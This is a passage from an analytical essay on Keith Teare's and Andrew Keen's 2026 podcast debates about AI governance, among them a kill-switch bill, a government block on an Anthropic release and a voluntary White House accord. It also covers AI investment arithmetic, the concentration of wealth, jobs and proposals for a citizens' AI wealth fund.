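The charge has some merit. Altman had asked for licensing as early as 2023, and Axios notes that Amodei had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release. But Amodei wanted it to act on mandatory tests and outside assessments that showed unacceptable risk. Instead, he got a 90-minute deadline after a competitor complained, under a law written for exports.

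Teare's explanation also leaves out much of the politics. Hyperdimensional describes Anthropic as a company the administration already regarded as an enemy. The Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and it supported Democratic candidates. These quarrels would have caused Anthropic trouble even if Amodei had never mentioned danger. But they don't explain the limits on OpenAI, which the Trump adviser David Sacks had recently praised for making a comparable model widely available. If Keen's account of those limits is right, Teare has a point that the government's desire for control had grown beyond its feud with Anthropic.

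The episode also weakens his usual argument against the state, that governments are too slow for AI, because this one moved within hours. It failed because it had no settled procedure, published no evidence and gave the company no way to appeal. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc". Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, wanted a technically capable agency to assess each company's strongest models regularly, perhaps every quarter, including those not yet on sale. She thought tests tied to a release date would always be under commercial pressure to finish quickly.

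### The kill switch bill

On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. In an emergency, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records. Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and up to $20 million a day for one that defies a shutdown order.

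In his notes to episode 2984, Keen called the bill the "Kill Bill" and presented it as regulatory capture, this time in the proper sense. He wrote that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI were backing it and "cynically seeking to set their current market dominance in stone".

The published list of supporters doesn't confirm this. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, names advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies may have expressed support elsewhere, but the listed groups campaign for tighter control of the leading laboratories. ControlAI's Connor Leahy told Axios in June that "regulation should never come from industry".

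Teare's suspicion deserves more attention than the list of supporters suggests, because a bill can favour large companies even if they didn't ask for it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. If the law covered models with published weights, it might be impossible to release them legally, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their cheapest competition. Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies and models are covered. Small developers of weaker models probably wouldn't be, since the bill is aimed at the most powerful systems.

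Teare's opposition to the bill is still hard to square with his picture of AI as a prisoner behind doors that humans control. After June, he can reasonably object to letting the government shut an AI system down, but the bill's requirement that companies keep a working off switch follows almost directly from his own argument. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Under a statute with graduated steps, companies would at least know what to expect.

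Lieu was still pressing for the bill on 6 August, telling CNBC that Congress needed to pass it "this year", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

### Slowing down by agreement

In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks, one of Amodei's critics in Washington, had by then compared what Amodei wanted to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which Americans associate with queues and forms. Amodei defended himself on X, and Kahn pointed out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one example. Teare's complaint about slow government is similar to Sacks's, so Teare also needs to answer Kahn's point.

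On 12 September Amodei went further and called on the whole industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that he wanted to let safety measures catch up. He told CBS News that the speed of progress was a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation, and that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown.

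Teare replied the next day that people who truly feared self-improving AI should want to shut it down. That seems hard to reconcile with his view in 2023, when he compared regulators to a king ordering back the tide.

There are practical reasons to want something in between. Kahn's newsletter notes that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack and added security controls, so at least one company can pause briefly. That doesn't show that rivals would all stop together, or that anyone could slow a system already improving itself. But a slowdown before that point could give people time to find out whether they can control such a system. The writer Robin Sloan, describing a march for a halt to the AI race, quotes the Anthropic Institute's view that the world should "have the option" to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Sloan adds that businesses and researchers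 could spend decades absorbing the models that already exist.

Teare's suspicion of the companies also leads him to reject a voluntary slowdown, which needs no regulator and so ought to be easier for him to accept than a law. Because he doesn't trust governments to restrain AI or its leading companies to restrain themselves together, the missing details of his institute matter more.

The White House chose to make an agreement with the companies on AI, which the administration had decided to call "super intelligence". Trump and the heads of several of the companies announced the agreement on 29 September. *Tech Execs Try Not To Laugh At Trump On White House Driveway* (Christopher, 2026) includes a transcript in which a reporter asks whether it is binding and Trump replies, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

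The former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Anyone who shares Teare's fear of regulatory capture should find that objection persuasive. The accord brings the government and the largest companies together, which is what Teare complained about in June, and it lacks both the independence he wanted from an institute and the legal force of Lieu's bill.

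## Who gets the power and the wealth?

Teare's approach to governing AI leaves a few companies in charge of developing it, and he expects those companies to become enormously valuable. In a 2025 episode he described the $3 trillion then going into AI as "predestined". Keen wrote in his introduction on Keen On America that this kind of argument amounted to "about $3 trillion worth of madness". Teare disliked The Economist's question about what would happen if the investment went wrong, and he complained more broadly of a West "ashamed" of its Enlightenment values.

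### Three trillion dollars

Teare defends the $3 trillion of spending by arguing that it is small compared with the company value AI will create. He expects AI to add $20 trillion to the world's yearly output (GDP) by 2035, and he multiplies that by 20 to get $400 trillion of company value.

The multiplication is wrong because it treats GDP as profit. Investors often value a company at 20 times its yearly profit, but GDP counts everything an economy produces, and more than half of that usually goes to workers. If a tenth of the extra $20 trillion became profit, the same multiple would give $40 trillion. That would still be a good return on $3 trillion, so the mistake doesn't prove Keen right, but correcting it leaves far less room for error in the forecast.

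Teare also predicts economic growth of 20% a year, which contradicts his forecast that AI will add $20 trillion to world output in a decade. World output was about $117 trillion in 2025, so a single year of 20% growth would add about $23 trillion. Adding $20 trillion over ten years requires growth of only about 1.6% a year, or a little over 4% a year if it comes on top of ordinary growth of 3%. Both forecasts appear in Keen's introduction, in Keen's words, and Teare may have put them more carefully on air.

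His second defence was that individual companies could fail without the boom failing. He pointed to the Channel Tunnel between England and France, which ruined many of its investors but still carries trains. He argued that a trained model likewise keeps its value when its owner goes bankrupt. But unlike a tunnel, which lasts for generations, AI models go out of date in months. Teare said in the 7 February 2026 conversation, which Keen On America published with a transcript, that Google's model was "a generation behind again" after three weeks of releases by competitors. He had also just stopped using software he had built for his newsletter, because OpenAI's new agents did the job better.

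A deeper problem with the forecast is that the companies can be worth $400 trillion only if they keep prices well above their costs, and then the abundance is mostly theirs. Teare expects AI to push the cost of making things close to zero. If competition pushes prices down as well, customers get most of the benefit and the companies never become worth that much.

### Five funds and a pyramid

Teare is an optimist about AI, but he acknowledges that the money is going to very few people. According to Keen On America, he argued in an early episode, "Where is the Money", that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple were gaining most from AI, while musicians, writers and filmmakers still struggled to earn a living online. By February 2026 he saw a different but no larger group of winners, and had demoted Microsoft and Amazon to "utilities" that rent out computing power.

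That February Teare told Keen that about five funds were raising and spending most venture capital and "sucking the air out of the room". Seed investors, who back companies before anyone else has heard of them, lost out. In episode 2877, from April 2026, he said that five funds received 75% of venture capital raised and five companies received 75% of venture money invested. According to Keen On, he also cited the economics writer Noah Smith, who thought that two to five companies might end up with all the money and power. Teare said this was how capitalism works, since carmaking and banking had also gone from many companies to a few. Even so, he called how society benefits the most important question of the era, in the same episode in which he declared that AI was not dangerous.

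Teare's usual reason for not worrying about monopolies comes from his doctorate, which argued that new entrants always eclipse older companies, according to Keen On's *D-Day for AI* (2026). But new entrants need early investors, who Teare says are short of money. He runs a venture firm, so he knows the business well, but he is also complaining about his own competitors. In the same June episode, he said he had tried to buy shares in SpaceX's stock market listing through his broker and expected to get none. Most Americans won't be able to buy shares in the listing either if a Palo Alto venture capitalist can't.

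In May 2026 Teare described influence over history as a pyramid, with a few people at the top who have far more of it than everyone at the base. In his view, most people receive change rather than make it. In his notes on Keen On America, Keen asks who is at the top now, and whether they share "your values" or anyone else's.

Teare had already given Keen a discouraging answer. In February he called Altman "somewhat deceitful and devious" and accused Amodei of lying in his advertising, and in April he described Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as sociopathic. Only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came off well. Teare thought the others could mature as he had. He recalled believing, when he ran RealNames, that he could beat Microsoft, and learning from the loss that he couldn't control everything. But the men he was criticising may not learn the same lesson, because they run giant companies and RealNames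 was a small one.

The pyramid also undermines his objection in April to The Economist's video on how to control the five men running AI. He said judging the industry by its chief executives was like judging a film by its leading actor's personality. If a few people do have most of the influence, their personalities matter a great deal, and The Economist was right to ask about them.

### Jobs, hobbies and boredom

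Since 2023, Teare has looked forward to a future in which nobody has to work. He expects paid jobs to disappear and people to keep working on whatever they care about. In a conversation about abundance, probably from 2025, he argued that most people do jobs they don't love to pay for the things they do love. Keen replied that most people have no hobbies and like having jobs, and he doubted that they wanted a world of "ubiquitous stamp collectors or novelists" (Keen On America).

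Teare has been less certain about when this will happen. On 7 February 2026 he thought the latest agents were "the starting point" of a crisis of human labour, but he expected no huge change in the job market within a few months. A week later he relayed Amodei's prediction that all white-collar jobs might be gone in two years. Keen On's *Two Years Till We're Cooked*, published on 15 February, reports Teare's response that the future of life was at stake, not just jobs. AI had cut his weekly work on his newsletter from six hours to under one, and he was glad to have the time to make videos. Keen wrote that the rest of us "may not have the luxury of choosing". This is a good objection, because Teare owns the newsletter and keeps the time he saves, while an employee may be given more work or lose the job.

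Teare's account of which jobs will last changed within weeks. In late April he thought they would be in the "relational sector", where people want to deal with another person. Keen On's *Adulting* lists teachers among these jobs, along with nurses, therapists and live performers. On 6 June, as Keen reports in *D-Day for AI?* (2026), Teare said that AI would decimate teachers. Perhaps he meant that AI would replace lectures but spare the personal side of teaching, a distinction that would matter to a teacher deciding whether to retrain.

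On 10 May, the two men had their most direct argument about what kind of society to aim for. In an editorial called "Civilization: What Is Worth Doing", Teare imagined a society in which everyone is fed and warm, people work only if they choose to, and government shrinks until hardly anyone notices it. "That sounds incredibly boring," Keen told him. "I don't want to live in that kind of society." Teare conceded that some things would stay scarce, and joked that Germans would still put their towels out at dawn to claim the beach.

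Keen's reaction is a matter of taste. He publishes an interview almost every day and would probably continue in Teare's society, where nobody has to stop working. The stronger point behind his joke is that a job gives people company, standing and some bargaining power, as well as money. People can't threaten to strike if nobody needs to employ them, and if government has also faded away, it is hard to see what would make the owners of the machines keep everyone fed and warm.

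### Is progress a straight line?

Teare's confidence in that society depends on his view of history. A few days before the May conversation, the podcaster Patrick Wyman had told Keen that there are many civilisations, that they are full of failure and that none is inevitable. Teare answered that there is one civilisation, and that its progress has been broadly linear over the past two hundred years. Keen suspected that the present was "a nonlinear moment masquerading as progress". According to the episode's takeaways, both views are right at different scales. That is reasonable as history, since average incomes and life expectancy have risen enormously in two centuries despite two world wars, but it is less comforting to people living through a bad stretch.

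In the same conversation Teare said that humanity was at a fork in the road, an idea he had described more fully in an undated episode about whether AI abundance was Silicon Valley's biggest lie. One path led to a "techno-feudal nightmare" in which a few people own everything, and the other to a "techno-socialist cornucopia" in which everyone prospers. Keen On America records his warning that without deliberate human action, abundance could turn into its opposite. This view is much easier to defend than the idea of a single inevitable path, and it means that the good outcome is not "predestined", whatever he thinks of the investment.

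Keen doubted the pessimists too. He and Teare had discussed Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly warned in the 1970s that a growing population would soon use up the planet's resources. Keen concluded that most people, doomers and optimists alike, are probably wrong about AI.

### From a robot tax to a wealth fund

Keen called for redistribution early in the boom in AI companies' valuations. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that shook confidence in its American competitors, and people called it a "Sputnik moment". In *Why we need some Sputnik Thinking on Wealth Redistribution*, Keen wanted similar urgency about sharing the wealth. He took up Bill Gates's idea of a tax on robots to fund a basic income for everyone. In 2016 he had thought it absurd to expect a government to support people who don't work. Either the prospect of mass unemployment had changed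 his mind, or he was describing what should happen rather than what would.

Teare's first remedy, which he proposed in the abundance conversation, was far more drastic. He favoured corporate taxes of up to 98% on automated production, which he thought would create something "better than the Swedish system". Such a tax would undermine the calculation he used to defend the investment boom. If AI companies earned $2 trillion a year and paid 98% of it in tax, they would keep $40 billion. At 20 times profit, they would be worth $800 billion, much less than the $3 trillion investors had put in.

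By June 2026 Teare no longer favoured taxes. Keen expected him to dismiss Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted to tax their profits heavily. Teare instead gave them credit for "having the conversation". But he objected that taxing, centralising and spending appeals to few people, and that old-economy interests such as teachers' unions had captured the senators' approach.

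In July, in episode 2976, Teare made his own proposal that every consequential AI company put some of its equity into a Human Wealth Fund for all citizens, modelled on the sovereign wealth fund in which Norway invests its oil money. Keen explains the reasoning in *Who Owns Intelligence?* using Teare's comparison to a bottling plant. The intelligence in an AI model comes from everything people have written and learned, so nobody can own it. A company that charges for it is like one that seizes the Earth's water and sells it back in plastic bottles. Teare approves of private companies doing the bottling, which he thinks they do better than governments, but he wants everyone to own a share of the plant.

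The comparison explains why people who have never invested in AI might deserve a share. It is less clear why the share should be a gift, since a bottler who uses someone else's spring owes the owner a fee. The fund would also pay a novelist whose books trained the models the same amount as someone who has never written anything, so it would do little for the writers and musicians whose losses Teare had described in "Where is the Money".

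### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI had already suggested something very similar in an April 2026 policy paper, which outlined a public wealth fund in which AI companies would pool donated shares for citizens' benefit. Early in July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and cited Altman's argument that a public stake was the best way to share the gains from AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based its figure on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. The plan also included stakes in Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of which had agreed to it.

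Sanders's bill would instead impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. Tom's Hardware reported that his office expected this to create a $7 trillion fund, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year.

The first of Keen's three objections to Teare's fund was that America isn't Norway, which he described as a tiny, homogeneous country that dislikes great individual wealth. Size matters more here than culture. Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion for some 5.6 million people, or roughly $350,000 each, and the United States would need about $120 trillion to match that. Norway raises the money by taxing oil companies' profits at 78% and owning stakes in the fields, not by waiting for donations. Its government spends part of the fund through the ordinary budget rather than sending citizens cheques. Teare's plan is closer to Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly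 dividend, and his method of raising the money is closer to Altman's than to Norway's.

Keen's second objection was that the founders wouldn't cooperate. Musk and Altman weren't on speaking terms, Altman and Amodei loathed each other, and Altman and Amodei were both busy planning to list their companies. So far he has been right about the fund, since OpenAI's offer attracted no public partners. But his objection applies only to a voluntary scheme. A law like Sanders's would avoid this problem, because rivals have to pay the same taxes even if they hate each other.

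His third was that what Silicon Valley gives away "turns out to be exorbitantly expensive". In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a July podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Patterson and Sebastian Mallaby suggest how this might apply to a government stake in OpenAI. Mallaby thought that, before OpenAI listed its shares, Altman wanted to show investors that the government was on his side and would steer contracts to the company. He pointed out that after the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, the commerce secretary urged other technology companies to buy Intel's chips, and its share price rose nearly 400%. Mallaby also feared that the government might help a company it partly owned even when this was against the national interest.

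Teare should find that worrying, given how strongly he objects to the government's closeness to the AI companies. In episode 2984, Keen reports Teare's answer that he wants ownership, not nationalisation. If citizens held the shares directly, politicians would have less to gain from favouring the companies. But millions of people receiving yearly payments from AI shares might also vote against anything that lowered those payments, including safety rules. In September Keen made a similar point about the whole economy. He thought it depended so heavily on AI and the coming stock market listings of AI companies that nobody would shut AI down without a catastrophe (*Shut Up or Shut Down?*).

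For all this, Keen agreed that Teare's question about who owns the intelligence "is the right one".

### What a share would pay

How much a fund like this could do depends on its size. Suppose the big AI companies are worth a combined $5 trillion and give the fund 5% of their shares. It would hold $250 billion. If it paid out 3% a year, it would have $7.5 billion to divide among 340 million Americans, or about $22 each. The table shows the results for other stakes and valuations, with the same 3% payout.

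| Stake | Value of the companies | Size of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $852 billion (OpenAI alone) | $42.6 billion | about $4 |
| 5% | $5 trillion | $250 billion | about $22 |
| 50% | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | about $221 |
| 5% | $14 trillion (implied by Sanders's figures) | $700 billion | about $62 |
| 50% | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | about $618 |
| 5% | $400 trillion (Teare's 2025 figure) | $20 trillion | about $1,765 |

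Sanders's $1,000 would need a payout of nearly 5%. Even at Teare's own implausible valuation, a 5% stake would pay less than $150 a month. A basic income of $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $136 trillion. The fund and its payments could grow, but it might have trouble paying anything at first. Mallaby says OpenAI is losing money, and a fund whose companies pay no dividends has to sell shares to raise cash.

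So a 5% fund might make Americans feel they had a stake in AI, but it couldn't replace their wages. It wouldn't give them much power either. Sanders wants voting shares and board seats. The Next Web notes that nobody had settled what votes would come with OpenAI's 5%, and a non-profit foundation already controls the company. Teare's fund would leave his pyramid much the same. He had also reported in April that in Altman's own best case, abundance raises everyone's standard of living and makes inequality worse.

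### The book Teare wrote in a week

Within a week of proposing the fund on the show, Teare had used AI to write a book about it, *Who Owns Intelligence*. His editorial that week discussed AI's enemies, playing on the title of Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He considered most of these enemies "good people", including authors and workers unprepared for the speed of change.

Keen gave the episode a subtitle suggesting that using AI to write books might not be "in the Interest of Man". He cited the philosopher Michel Foucault's 1966 prediction that man would disappear like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Teare defended the book as self-realisation. Keen ended by joking that this was really episode 1984.

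In September, Teare and Keen discussed how the journalist Kevin Roose had worked on *The AGI Chronicles*. Roose planned the structure himself, then let AI do what he estimated was three or four years' work in one year. Teare said he had followed the same process for *The Human Dividend*, which may be the July book under a new title or a second book. This fits what Teare had told Keen in February, that AI doesn't make people smarter but helps them use the intelligence they have.

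On this account the book expresses Teare, because he had made its argument to Keen on air the week before the AI wrote it up. The sentences are less clearly his, and by his own bottling plant comparison, whatever the AI contributed came from everybody. But Keen's worry applies even if the book expresses Teare, because a man who can publish a book in a week competes with authors who need years and could help put them out of work.
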